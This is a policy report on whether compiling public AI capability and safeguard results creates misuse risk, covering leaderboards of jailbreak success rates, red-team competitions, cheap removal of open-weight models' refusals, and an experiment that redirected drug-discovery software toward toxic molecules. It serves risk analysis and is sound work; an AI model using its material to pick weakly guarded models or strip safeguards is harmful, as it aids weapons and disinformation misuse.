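# Whether compiling public AI capability and safety results creates new misuse risk

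## What gets compiled, and what information each kind carries

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers, government institutes and universities test AI models for abilities that people could misuse, such as finding flaws in software or advising on work with dangerous viruses. They also test the safeguards meant to stop models from helping with such tasks. Many of the findings are public but scattered across research papers, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, company blogs and news reports. Several organisations now gather them into catalogues, leaderboards, databases and data sets.

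In this report, a compilation is a set of items gathered and organised from sources that were already public. People disagree about whether making one adds any danger. Some argue that gathering the items saves a malicious reader some work. Others think open compilations do more good than harm, and still others think it depends on what the compilation contains and who can access it.

Suppose fifty papers each report one model's score on the same hazardous task, and somebody copies the scores into one table and ranks the models. The scores are not new, but the ranking appears in none of the papers. Without the table, a reader would have to know that all fifty papers existed and read each one to learn which model did best. It is less clear how much the ranking would help someone with bad intentions. Choosing a model may never have been the obstacle, and even if it was, that person might have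 found the best one by trying three or four, or might find that the top-ranked model refuses to answer.

### The vocabulary of information hazards

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Four of the types it lists matter for compilations.

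A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, because a well-prepared developer may be able to work those out alone. Sometimes just showing that something is possible is enough encouragement. An attention hazard arises when someone points to especially potent ideas or data, even if these are already "known". A template hazard comes from information that passes by example, as when a firm copies the way a rival organises its work or a person imitates a bad role model.

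Of the four, the attention hazard fits a compilation of public items most closely, because it requires no new information. Bostrom reasoned that an adversary must search among countless ways to do harm, and anyone who singles out the most promising ones shortens that search. He added that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can also draw attention to it. His paper is a typology, and he expressly set aside how common or serious these harms are and how they compare with the benefits of information. Calling something an attention hazard therefore identifies a possible harm without estimating its size.

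Practical obscurity is the protection that public information has because it is scattered and hard to find. For example, few people will ever read a public record kept in the basement of a provincial archive. Compilers aim to make such information easier to find, which is partly why the classification of compilations is a separate legal question.

Marginal risk is the risk that a publication adds in a world that already has search engines, textbooks and capable AI models. Uplift is the measured gain in a person's ability to complete a harmful task when given some aid. Researchers usually estimate it by giving the aid to one group and withholding it from another. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the AI Security Institute (the British government body that tests advanced models), describes a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for a virology procedure. Some had the help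 of frontier models, the most advanced ones available, and others had only the internet. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with the models, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Because the other group had the internet, the figure estimates what the models added to ordinary searching. It concerns written plans, though, and a feasible plan is still some way from a finished experiment. Researchers could use the same design to test the uplift from a compilation.

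### Five kinds of compilation

**Capability catalogues** show what AI systems can do, usually as scores by model and task. The AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched one, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in late 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, most public data on model safety comes from developers' own testing, and the tracker is meant to bring independent evaluations together. In early December 2026 it held 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring models). Gray Swan sorts its measurements into nine risk areas and classes four of them as catastrophic: chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Since September 2024 it has also run 19 competitions in which it pays members of the public to attack models.

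Two of the benchmarks rank 54 models by how well their safeguards hold when someone seeks help with chemical or biological weapons. The score is the chance that an attack breaks the safeguard in one attempt. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4% on the chemical test and 2.9% on the biological one. These scores measure refusal rather than capability, since a model with a poor score might still give useless advice. Anyone may reuse the charts and their data under an open licence. The test items stay private, which Gray Swan says is to keep them out of models' training data, so the effect on misuse is a by-product.

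The tracker looks like the table of fifty models, but Gray Swan's own researchers write the benchmarks and run each new model on them, so the scores were not already public. New testing is probably hard to avoid in a good catalogue, because separate papers seldom test models in the same way and ranking their scores together would mislead. Scores also go out of date. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that published *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, runs a similar tracker of refusals and found that a model's score could change from one day to the next. It took this as evidence that developers were adjusting their safeguards.

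**Trend reports** pool results to show how capabilities or safety are changing over time. The AI Security Institute released its report in December 2025, after two years of tests on more than 30 systems. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the Institute drew mainly on its own results, which it had until then shared mostly within government and with AI companies, so the report made new information public. Unlike a leaderboard, the report did not set out to compare named models or developers, and it withheld the details of high-risk test tasks expressly to prevent misuse. A reader could learn that models in 2025 completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, compared with just over a tenth of the time in early 2024, but not which model to use.

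**Risk and incident collections** describe what might go wrong or has gone wrong. The largest collection of possible risks is probably the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks drawn from published classification schemes. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024, *The AI Risk Repository*) searched the literature systematically, copied out each risk with its quotation and page number, and coded it as the original source presented it. The codes record whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. A second scheme divides the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *December 2025 Update* (2025) took the total past 1,700 coded risks, and the repository's four releases have added 74 frameworks in all.

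Each entry in the repository describes a category of harm, such as the use of AI to develop weapons, without giving a method. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm together made up 5% of the risks in the 2025 edition that Slattery and colleagues analysed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the repository, justifies it on the grounds that the research is scattered across academic papers, technical reports and overlapping frameworks. The Initiative describes this scatter as an obstacle for decision-makers, though it counts as protection under the idea of practical obscurity.

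*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) covers past AI incidents. The researchers started with about 683 million raw records, nearly all of them news articles. They filtered these by keyword and then by language model, which left about 777,100 reports about AI risk, and kept the 264,776 that described a concrete event. Software then grouped reports of the same event, producing 54,386 incidents. A user therefore gets one record in place of about five articles on average, although nearly 30% of the incidents rest on a single report.

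About 18% of RiskNet's labels fall under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The figure is imprecise because a model assigned the labels and scored only 0.58 for subdomains, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues released a sample openly and offer the full set on request. They attribute the restriction to the size of the data and the licences on some of the news. As with Gray Swan's private test items, the reasons for limiting access have little to do with misuse.

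**Test-question sets** are the source of the scores in a catalogue, and some draw partly on published work. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, from the software company LatchBio, describes a 2026 set that combines 61 routine analyses adapted from the scientific literature with 46 fictional tasks that resemble real research but conceal a biosecurity hazard. Across 16 configurations of models and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. LatchBio also posts the trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what a model did and contain much more information than a refusal rate.

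Other question sets contain information that an online search would not find. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* covers one that AI laboratories use, a virology set whose questions should be impossible to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas. If specialists do that badly with a search engine, releasing the questions with their answers would give the public practical knowledge that was not conveniently available before. That would be an ordinary disclosure, and collecting the questions into a set would add little to its risk.

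**Domain data for training** is specialised material, such as genetic sequences or published laboratory procedures, that someone assembles for a model to learn from. The compiler may use it to train a new model or to fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen data set. Because the compilation is mainly for a machine, scattered sources pose a different problem than they do for a human reader, who tires of going through them. Training needs many examples in a consistent format, and someone has to collect and clean them. Biological data is the main example, and the one for which scientists have proposed tiers of access.

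### Which kind carries which material

The most useful list of what can be hazardous in AI testing is in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres. The paper recommends more testing for dangerous capabilities and identifies four kinds of material that testers should be careful about sharing.

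- **Results** can show that a new offensive technology works, and so attract investment in it. Their analogy was the atomic bomb in the 1940s, whose most valuable secret, by one account, was that it was possible.
- **Evaluation datasets** are dual-use, because someone else could fine-tune a model on the questions meant for testing it.
- **Elicitation techniques** are the methods that testers use to draw a capability out of a model, including clever prompts and well-chosen fine-tuning data. Shevlane and colleagues urged most care where a technique took creativity, expert knowledge or long experiment to find.
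- **Trained models** are a hazard when researchers deliberately give a model a dangerous ability in order to study it. Where doing so is a research advance in itself, the paper compares the work to "gain-of-function" research in virology, in which scientists give a virus new properties.

The list is based on expert judgment, not measurements of harm, and is more about new test material than about compiling existing material. The table below approximately matches its hazards to the five kinds of compilation.

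| Kind of compilation | Material it carries | Nearest hazard in Bostrom's terms | Were the items already public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability catalogues | Results for named models | Attention | Often not: Gray Swan runs its own tests |
| Trend reports | Pooled results | Idea | Mostly not, for the AI Security Institute |
| Risk and incident collections | None of the four; categories and accounts of events | Idea, attention, template | Yes, apart from some licensed news |
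| Test-question sets | Evaluation datasets | Data | Some are, some deliberately are not |
| Domain data for training | Fine-tuning data, a part of elicitation | Data | Often |

Shevlane and colleagues were worried about results that demonstrated something new. A refusal rate on a leaderboard does not do that, but an attacker could use it to find the model with the weakest safeguards. Incident collections are not on their list, but a record of how a fraud succeeded may serve as a template in Bostrom's sense if it contains enough detail. Other kinds of results also contain some information about elicitation. For example, the AI Security Institute reported that software built around a model raised success on programming tasks by almost 40% in late 2024. A reader learns from this that the approach works, but does not get the software. None of the five kinds contains trained models, although domain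 data can help to produce one.

The last column is relevant to the dispute over compiling. The MIT repository comes closest to a pure compilation, and its contents are about as far from usable instructions as any in the table. The catalogues and trend reports, which get more attention, consist largely of new measurements. If one of them did harm, much of the blame would belong to the decision to run and publish the tests, which an argument about compilation doesn't address. Domain data is the awkward case because it can consist entirely of published items and still directly help someone train a model.

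Publication can also do harm even if no reader is malicious. Shevlane and colleagues warned that test questions posted online may end up in a model's training data, after which a good score no longer indicates a low risk. They also warned that a developer who learns from shared results that it is falling behind its competitors may be tempted to spend less time on safety to catch up.

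## The case that compiling creates a risk of its own

People who take this view accept that every item in a compilation was already public. They argue that a reader may still be unable to use public information because it is too scattered or contains mistakes that only an expert would notice. Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard supports part of their case.

The fullest version of the argument comes from biosecurity. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares a dangerous project to a puzzle. Publishing one piece is less hazardous when many of the others remain unknown, and the most hazardous piece is the one that is hardest to discover. That piece may be tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists learn in the lab and seldom write down. Lewis and colleagues had single research papers in mind, so applying this to compilations takes an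 extra step. If each piece becomes more hazardous as the others become known, then compiling them may make every one more hazardous.

They also argued that the danger depends on who is likely to misuse the information. A few highly skilled adversaries probably already know anything easy to discover, or will soon work it out, so defenders lose little by sharing it. But if there are many unskilled adversaries, a lot of them would not work out even an easy insight alone. A skilled person could find everything in a compilation of public material without it, which suggests any added risk comes mainly from unskilled people.

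Scientific papers have some protection against such readers, partly by accident. Their authors use jargon, leave out know-how and sometimes choose not to mention a misuse that an expert could infer. Lewis and colleagues called all of these "security by obscurity" and warned that they may not last as science becomes more accessible. A good compiler tends to remove these protections by explaining the jargon and stating what the findings imply.

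### Six ways a compilation could help someone do harm

Combining documents can reveal something that none of them shows alone. If a town's bus company publishes its timetable and the cinema publishes its programme, anyone can compare the two to work out which films end after the last bus. Security officials call this the mosaic effect, and they raised it soon after the US government launched Data.gov, a site that collects public data sets from federal agencies, in 2009. According to Route Fifty's *Worried about security?* (2014), security agencies warned that someone could combine the data to learn things no single data set recorded, such as how often trucks moved between agency locations.

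Data.gov grew from 47 data sets to more than 90,000. Forty-seven data sets make 1,081 possible pairs, and 90,000 make about four billion. The data sets in most pairs are unrelated, but an agency cannot tell which are related by looking only at its own files. David McClure, a government official who had worked on the site, concluded that most agencies checked their data for personal information and then posted it without knowing how other people might combine it.

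Few actual problems are on record, however. Marion Royal, who ran the site, said that his staff had only once asked an agency to re-examine a data set, and he thought the mosaic effect was probably not a huge threat in practice. His count leaves out any combination that the staff failed to notice. *The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010) notes that insignificant facts can uncontroversially become significant in combination, but that people in national-security disputes usually offer the theory as an argument. US officials can classify a compilation on similar reasoning. The general truth doesn't establish that a particular set of facts combines into anything dangerous.

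A plausible example in AI would be joining a catalogue of model capabilities to a table of refusal rates. This would produce a short list of models that are good at a task and rarely refuse to help with it, which neither source contains on its own.

A compilation also shortens the search. A birdwatcher looking for a rare warbler could read the newsletters of forty local clubs, or find the same sightings on one national page. This is probably the most plausible of the six mechanisms, but how much it matters depends on what the reader has to do after the search.

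Ranking adds a judgment about which item is strongest or weakest. If a cycling magazine gathers published test results for bicycle locks and ranks them by how long each lock resists a thief, buyers can use the list to find strong locks and thieves can use it to find weak ones. Gray Swan's safeguard rankings can likewise help both people looking for strong safeguards and people looking for weak ones. Such a ranking is most useful to an attacker when the models differ widely and are hard to compare. Anyone can find out whether a model refuses by asking it, but a novice lacks the knowledge to judge whether its answer is any good. A novice may therefore gain more from a ranking of capability than from a ranking of refusals.

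Curation removes errors that a novice could not spot. If a beginner pieces together a ten-step bread recipe from different websites, and each step has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. If an editor checks the recipe and raises the chance for each step to 99%, the chance for the whole recipe rises to about 90%. These figures are invented and assume that the errors are independent. An experienced baker would have noticed most of the mistakes anyway, so they gain much less.

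Many compilers do no such checking. The MIT AI Risk Repository, for example, reproduces the risks in its sources along with any mistakes. Compilers can also introduce errors, as the weak scores for RiskNet's automatic labels suggest. Even a careful editor cannot supply tacit knowledge that is missing from the sources, and Lewis and colleagues thought such knowledge may be an important barrier to the misuse of biology.

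A uniform format lets software use a collection. A historian could read a hundred weather logs in different units and layouts one at a time, but a forecasting program needs them converted into a single table first. Data.gov asks agencies to post their data in one open format, and its software collects the files every night. Others can then find uses for the data that the compiler did not foresee. According to McClure, sensors at the US weather and ocean agency generate over a terabyte of data a day, and the agency uses only a fraction of it. Outside partners have found new uses for some of the rest.

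The last way compiling could create risk is by drawing attention to the results. Bostrom gives the harmless example of Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a book he considered rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues gave two more serious examples. American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own bioweapons programme, and Japan took the Geneva protocols' public renunciation of biological weapons as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons were useful.

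These cases are striking because neither adversary needed to learn anything technical. But both were reacting to governments, whose fears an enemy has good reason to study. A university's spreadsheet is a weaker signal, and the news already covers AI misuse regularly. A compilation would probably have to single out something the news had missed to have a large effect on adversaries' attention.

### How much a shorter search is worth

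Suppose, for illustration, that a person needs 100 hours to find and judge the sources for a project, and that a catalogue cuts this to 2. The catalogue saves 98 hours whatever the project is. If *L* hours of practical work follow, the share of total effort saved is 98 / (100 + *L*).

| Practical work after the search | Total without the catalogue | Total with the catalogue | Fall in total effort |
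|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 110 hours | 12 hours | 89% |
| 100 hours | 200 hours | 102 hours | 49% |
| 1,000 hours | 1,100 hours | 1,002 hours | 9% |
| 10,000 hours | 10,100 hours | 10,002 hours | 1% |

The catalogue cuts the total time by more than half only if the practical work takes less than 96 hours. In general, compiling matters most where finding and judging information is the bottleneck. For example, Lewis and colleagues note that even with perfect knowledge, only a state or something like one could build a nuclear weapon, whereas a single person could exploit a flaw in banking software.

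Most physical projects involve several other obstacles. In *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, Campbell, Herington and White (2026) described chemical misuse as a chain of steps from choosing a method through design, manufacture and testing to deployment, each of which takes expertise or resources to overcome. They distinguished between ordinary people, committed small groups and states, because the same barrier may stop one and hardly delay another. A catalogue mainly helps with the early steps.

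The amount of practical work can change over time. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) describes how models trained on biological data let researchers replace some laboratory trial and error with computer predictions. If tools like these cut the practical work in the example from 1,000 hours to 10, the effect of the catalogue would rise from 9% to 89% without any change to its contents. This is a good reason to follow Lewis and colleagues' advice to consider the hazard that information is likely to pose in the future as well as the hazard it poses now.

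AI may also shorten the search, which would make the catalogue matter less. If a chatbot had already cut the 100 hours to 5, the catalogue would save only 3 more. That is 20% of the total time when the practical work takes 10 hours, and 0.3% when it takes 1,000. The catalogue's marginal risk therefore depends on how hard the search is with today's tools. An estimate that assumes people would otherwise use a library card index would greatly exaggerate that risk.

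The calculation also assumes that the catalogue leaves the practical work unchanged, which may be wrong. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that information can substitute for other resources. For example, a curated set of instructions might spare someone a failed attempt. If the catalogue also reduced the practical work from 1,000 hours to 700, total effort would fall by 36% rather than 9%.

Hours saved are a poor measure of how much a compilation helps people who would never finish without it. Suppose 1,000 people want to do something difficult, and one in ten can find and judge the sources while one in a hundred can do the practical work. If these abilities are unrelated, about one person would have both. A catalogue that found and judged the sources for everyone would raise that number to about ten, even if the practical work took thousands of hours. This is probably the best argument for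 worrying about compilations in fields where the practical work is hard.

However, people who can do the practical work can probably also find the sources, since someone who can run a laboratory procedure has usually learned to read the literature on it. If ten people can do the work and all ten can find the sources, the same ten succeed with or without the catalogue. The size of the risk depends heavily on how many people could do the work but can't find out how, and trials with novices are a better guide to that number than reasoning from either extreme.

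### The drug-discovery experiment

A well-known experiment shows how software can put public data to harmful use. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new drugs, to speak about how someone might misuse this kind of software. The company's Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins ran the experiment to find out, and they published the results with two colleagues in 2022.

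Their software proposes new molecules and normally uses toxicity predictions to avoid dangerous ones. For the experiment, they made it favour toxic molecules instead. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the software generated 40,000 molecules using open-source data and less than six hours of computing. Some were known chemical weapons, although the team had not entered the exact structure of the nerve agent they used as a reference point. Many others were new, and the software predicted that some of these would be more toxic than that agent.

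Urbina and Ekins were uncomfortable with the result and stopped there. They did not narrow down the list by computer, and nobody on the team synthesised or tested any of the molecules. They also withheld operational details from the published account. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design, rightly concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software and how many candidates it would then produce, but not that the new molecules were toxic.

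Critics thought even this was less alarming than it sounded. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) replied that anyone who had worked in the field already knew that software for avoiding toxicity could also be used to find toxic molecules. He considered the practical threat very low, partly because no model can reliably predict whether chemists could make a given molecule at a reasonable cost. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that "what seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice." Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University was more worried, thinking that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development.

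Responsible researchers are unlikely to settle this disagreement by experiment. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (2024) advises people who use a computer to find a weakness to take as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard. Making the hazard could be a crime, and a successful demonstration could spread more hazardous information than the original theory did. The same reasoning applies to chemistry, so in both fields the public evidence will often stop just before the step that sceptics most want tested.

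The two sides draw opposite conclusions from this gap. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that regulation could be premature until someone shows that the technology readily leads to weapons. Lewis and colleagues generally treated uncertainty as a reason for caution, because underestimating a serious hazard does more harm than overestimating it. But they also described a case in which caution may have made it harder to discover that a danger was smaller than it seemed. In 2013, scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence. When other laboratories received samples of the organism, their results contradicted that finding.

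Uniform format is the one of the six mechanisms that the drug-discovery experiment illustrates best. A toxicity model learns from a large library of compounds with known effects, which would be hard if the measurements were spread across thousands of differently written papers. Such libraries exist mostly to protect people. Von Csefalvay mentions an American federal programme that has run more than sixty kinds of test on over 13,000 compounds, work that users of the public data don't have to do themselves. But the programme ran those tests itself, so it created much of what it published rather than compiling existing results.

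The experiment also shows how joining items can reveal a new relation, since the model used patterns across many compounds to propose new molecules. This makes it hard to make a data set safe by deleting the dangerous entries. Campbell and colleagues found that a model could still extrapolate to the sensitive region of a data set after they removed the sensitive examples. They ran their chemical test on a harmless property, a molecule's tendency to dissolve in fat, which shows that some questions about compiled data can be studied without a dangerous experiment.

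Search time, ranking and the removal of errors played no obvious part in the result. The publicity that followed is a better example of attention, but it came from the experiment, not the database behind it. The experiment also does not show how much the compiling contributed, because the team had its own commercial software, knew the field well, and did not repeat the work with scattered sources for comparison. Training experiments that vary only the data would give better evidence of this.

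### Would a list of links do the same?

If gathering public items is dangerous in itself, then even a plain list of links should carry some of the risk. Two of the mechanisms do apply to such a list. It shortens the search, and its title or choice of subject can draw attention to a possibility.

A list of links saves less time than a full catalogue because the reader still has to judge the sources. Suppose that 30 of the 100 hours in the earlier example are spent finding sources and 70 judging them, and that the links cut the search to 1 hour. If 10 hours of practical work follow, the links reduce total effort by 26%, compared with 89% for the catalogue. If 1,000 hours follow, they reduce it by less than 3%.

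Ranking results and presenting them in a uniform format takes more than a list of links, because someone has to extract the results and decide whether they are comparable. A list can do part of the curation by including only reliable sources, but correcting an error within a source means writing something new. A list can also make a new relation between two sources easier to find by placing them together, although the reader still has to notice it.

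The mechanisms that need this extra work are also the ones in which the compiler publishes new information, such as a corrected procedure or a ranking. Lewis and colleagues discuss a biological case in which the combination was what mattered. In 2011, researchers made a bird flu virus contagious between mammals in the laboratory, using mutations that all occurred in natural strains, but not all in the same one. Opponents still objected to publishing the modified sequences. The resulting papers were not compilations, however, because it took laboratory work to learn what the combination did.

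The argument is therefore more convincing for a synthesis than for a list, but a synthesis is open to the same objections as any other new publication. Someone could reasonably worry about a ranking of poorly guarded models without thinking that gathering public results is dangerous in general. The difference between a list and a synthesis may also be shrinking. A capable AI model could open every link in a list and build a table of the results, which would make the list almost as useful as the synthesis. If the model could find the sources itself, the reader wouldn't need the list at all.

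## The case for publishing compilations openly

People who want compilations to be public usually argue that compiling public results adds little risk, since anyone determined to find the results could already do so. They usually also argue that it brings large benefits, since regulators, buyers and researchers need figures they can compare. These claims need separate evidence, because a compilation could be harmless but useless, or could help the public a great deal but also help attackers.

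### Estimating what a catalogue adds

The debate over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, has produced a method for testing the claim about risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) reviewed seven studies of how people might misuse such models. In six of them, the analysis was too incomplete to show that the models added risk beyond existing technology such as web search. The paper proposed a six-step framework for analysing this added risk more completely. The framework also suits a catalogue, such as a public table that ranks fifty models by their scores on biology tests.

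An analyst starts by identifying who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would do harm. One plausible threat is a novice who uses the table to choose which model to ask for advice. A state weapons programme is a less plausible threat, because its scientists could test the models themselves.

Second, the analyst estimates the risk that exists without the table. The novice could read developers' announcements, look up individual papers or pick a well-known model. Third, the analyst lists the existing defences, such as models' refusals, account monitoring by companies that host models, and laws on who may possess dangerous pathogens. All of these would remain after the table was published, although it might steer the novice towards a model with weaker safeguards.

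The analyst asks what the table adds only at the fourth step. The table adds very little if the best model scores 84 and the famous models that the novice would have tried anyway score about 80. It adds more if the model that scores 84 is an obscure one with weak safeguards, which the novice would never have tried. These scores are invented, and only an uplift trial could give a real estimate.

The fifth step is to consider how easily defenders could respond. A company that hosts a poorly guarded model can strengthen its safeguards once the table shows they are weak, much as software companies can patch flaws listed in public catalogues. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The last step is to state the assumptions, mainly that choosing a model is a real obstacle, that a high test score means useful help in practice, and that the ranking stays accurate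 long enough to matter.

On this analysis, most tables of capability scores probably add little risk. The main exception would be a table that also identified capable open-weight models that rarely refuse harmful requests.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two kinds of misuse and got different results. They judged that open-weight models added little risk when used to find software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. But they found considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people, because the models let non-experts make images of a specific person and many could run on an ordinary phone. Their judgment about software flaws dates from February 2024 and may no longer hold, because models have become much better at cyber tasks since then.

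Whether open publication adds misuse risk also depends on the alternative, which could be not publishing at all or giving the table only to registered users. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that a restricted release is safe, because its safeguards may fail. If attackers could easily register under false names, publishing the table openly would add little risk beyond that of the restricted version.

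Kapoor and colleagues also said that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, so gaps in the evidence of danger do not establish that compiling adds little risk. People who favour publication sometimes need to show that a catalogue is safe, which is much harder than pointing out that nobody has shown it to be dangerous. The framework also leaves out the benefits of a release, the downsides of not releasing, and any harm nobody has thought of, so Kapoor and colleagues did not consider it a complete basis for deciding what to release.

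### What an attacker learns from a score

A common argument for publishing capability scores is that people cannot learn how to do a task from a model's score on it. For example, reading that a model answered 60% of a set of virology questions correctly does not teach you any virology.

A compilation of scores can show readers which model to ask for help with a dangerous task. If that model helps anyone who asks, this may be all they need from the compilation. The case for open publication is therefore strongest when the best models refuse dangerous requests, or when their advice would not be enough to complete the task. The case also applies only to scores, because test questions with answers, records of what a model did, and training data can all contain instructions.

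Researchers who publish tests of harmful capabilities sometimes add that attackers could run the tests themselves. In *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues asked ten models to write news articles supporting 20 false stories, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. They collected 1,200 articles and reported which models were most likely to comply. Vicuna and a version of GPT-3 readily produced convincing articles, while Falcon refused or added a disclaimer in over a third of cases.

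An attacker could use Vykopal and colleagues' comparison of models to choose one. In their ethics statement, the researchers argued that it was "trivially easy" for bad actors to check what the models could do, so the paper would help them only marginally. They also released the generated articles, noting that producing all of them with ChatGPT would cost about $10, and cited the security engineering motto that security through obscurity is not security. Lewis and colleagues, however, thought obscurity gave some protection in biology, though they doubted it would last.

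The argument works well for disinformation because the attacker can read an article and judge whether it is convincing. It works less well for biology, where a novice cannot tell good advice from bad. The example is also dated. Human reviewers found no safeguards in five of the ten models and did not assess three others. Developers have since made some models much harder to misuse. The AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get the older system to answer requests about biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get the newer one to do so.

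An attacker can stop at the first model that works, so a published ranking could save them much less than the 350 hours an expert would need to test fifty models at seven hours each. The Institute found that some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available attacks, which suggests that trying a handful of models would often be enough.

### When AI can do the compiling

A stronger argument for openness is that a capable AI model can now gather scattered sources on request. In the earlier search example, the catalogue became much less valuable once a chatbot did most of the searching. If that is realistic, withholding a catalogue does little to stop anyone from getting what it contains.

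*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with 200 tasks that closely resemble the work of compiling results. Each requires a system to collect public facts from the web and arrange them in a table. One task is to list every concert on Taylor Swift's tours over about 15 years, with the date, city and venue, and the full answer has 533 rows. The benchmark excludes any task that a person could finish in under ten minutes or with fewer than ten web pages.

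The best system completed 5% of the tasks without an error or omission, compared with 20% for individual people. The systems were much better at finding individual facts. With enough attempts, they approached 80% on a measure that combines the share of wanted facts a system finds with the share of its answers that are right.

More recent results are similar. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents search together. The system found about 80% of the wanted facts, and 84% of the facts it gave were correct, but only 59% of its rows were correct. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Web$hell*, ran simpler search agents on a sample of 100 tasks, using a model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series. The agents averaged about 66% on the combined measure, and each call to the model cost about a third of a US cent. The two studies used different systems and samples, so the lower figure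 does not mean that AI search is getting worse.

An imperfect table may be good enough for an attacker. Suppose an agent looks for fifty models' scores and has an 80% chance of finding each one. On average it will miss ten. It has a 20% chance of missing the best model, but if the omissions are independent, it has less than a 1% chance of missing all of the top three. An attacker who only needs a good model would usually find one, while a regulator who wants to know whether any model has passed a danger threshold needs all fifty scores to be found and correct.

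This is probably the best reason to think that AI search has reduced the value of catalogues to attackers more than their value to the public. But the calculation favours the agent. Omissions tend to cluster, since an agent that overlooks one report misses every score in it. The tasks that Wong and colleagues wrote also concern stable facts that ordinary search engines can find, whereas test results are messier. *League* (2025), which describes a system for building leaderboards from scientific papers on request, notes that details such as model size and the amount of training data vary a great deal between papers. Because of these differences, an agent can't make the scores comparable just by copying them into one table.

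AI models can also find more hazardous material than test scores. The AI Security Institute reported that models could find and retrieve genetic sequences from online databases without being given the sequences' names or told where to look. They still struggled to put the sequences together correctly.

#### Guarded models and open ones

One reply is that a company can make its model refuse suspicious requests and can ban the people who make them, but nobody can restrict the use of a file that people have already downloaded. Publishing the file would then give an attacker something that a guarded model would not.

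The reply is a better argument against publishing hazardous content than against publishing a leaderboard. A request to tabulate published test scores looks like ordinary research, and a guarded model would probably help with it. Refusing would block many honest users for little gain. A developer is more likely to have trained the model to refuse a request to collect dangerous laboratory procedures.

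People who favour openness can answer that attackers don't have to use a guarded model. The Institute found that basic techniques can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, and that users can switch off any extra monitoring. Its December 2025 report, citing outside data, put the performance of open models four to eight months behind that of closed ones. If the lag is still about that long, any skill at compiling sources that only guarded models have in January will probably be available without safeguards by September.

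A delay of a few months can still be useful. The Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time governments and companies have to prepare after defenders learn of a capability and before attackers can use it. Publishing a hazardous compilation would give up that time, but publishing a table of scores would give up much less, since guarded models would probably compile it anyway.

### What comparable figures make possible

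If AI can gather public results on request, an honest reader may not need a catalogue either. The case for publishing one therefore depends on what a good compiler adds, such as complete coverage, consistent tests and a clear record of where each figure came from.

Open compilations let regulators see differences between models that are hard to see in scattered results. Developers' own reports are a poor basis for comparison if each developer chooses its own tests. Suppose one developer reports that its model refused 95% of dangerous requests and another reports 80%. If they used different requests, the second model might be safer. With results from the same test, a regulator could tell which developer needed to improve, or check whether a worrying ability had spread from the best few models to many others. A hospital or school buying an AI system could use the same results to reject one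 with weak safeguards.

Compiling results also lets researchers find patterns that they could not see by studying one model. The AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a standard capability test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. This is useful to know because people might reasonably expect more capable models to be better at recognising malicious requests.

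The Institute also had a broader reason for publishing its trends. It argued that the pace of AI development has serious consequences for governments, industry and the public, who all need clear evidence to respond. The report was meant to give them a shared understanding of what AI can do and how well its safeguards work. This aim is reasonable, but it is not evidence that the report led readers to make better decisions.

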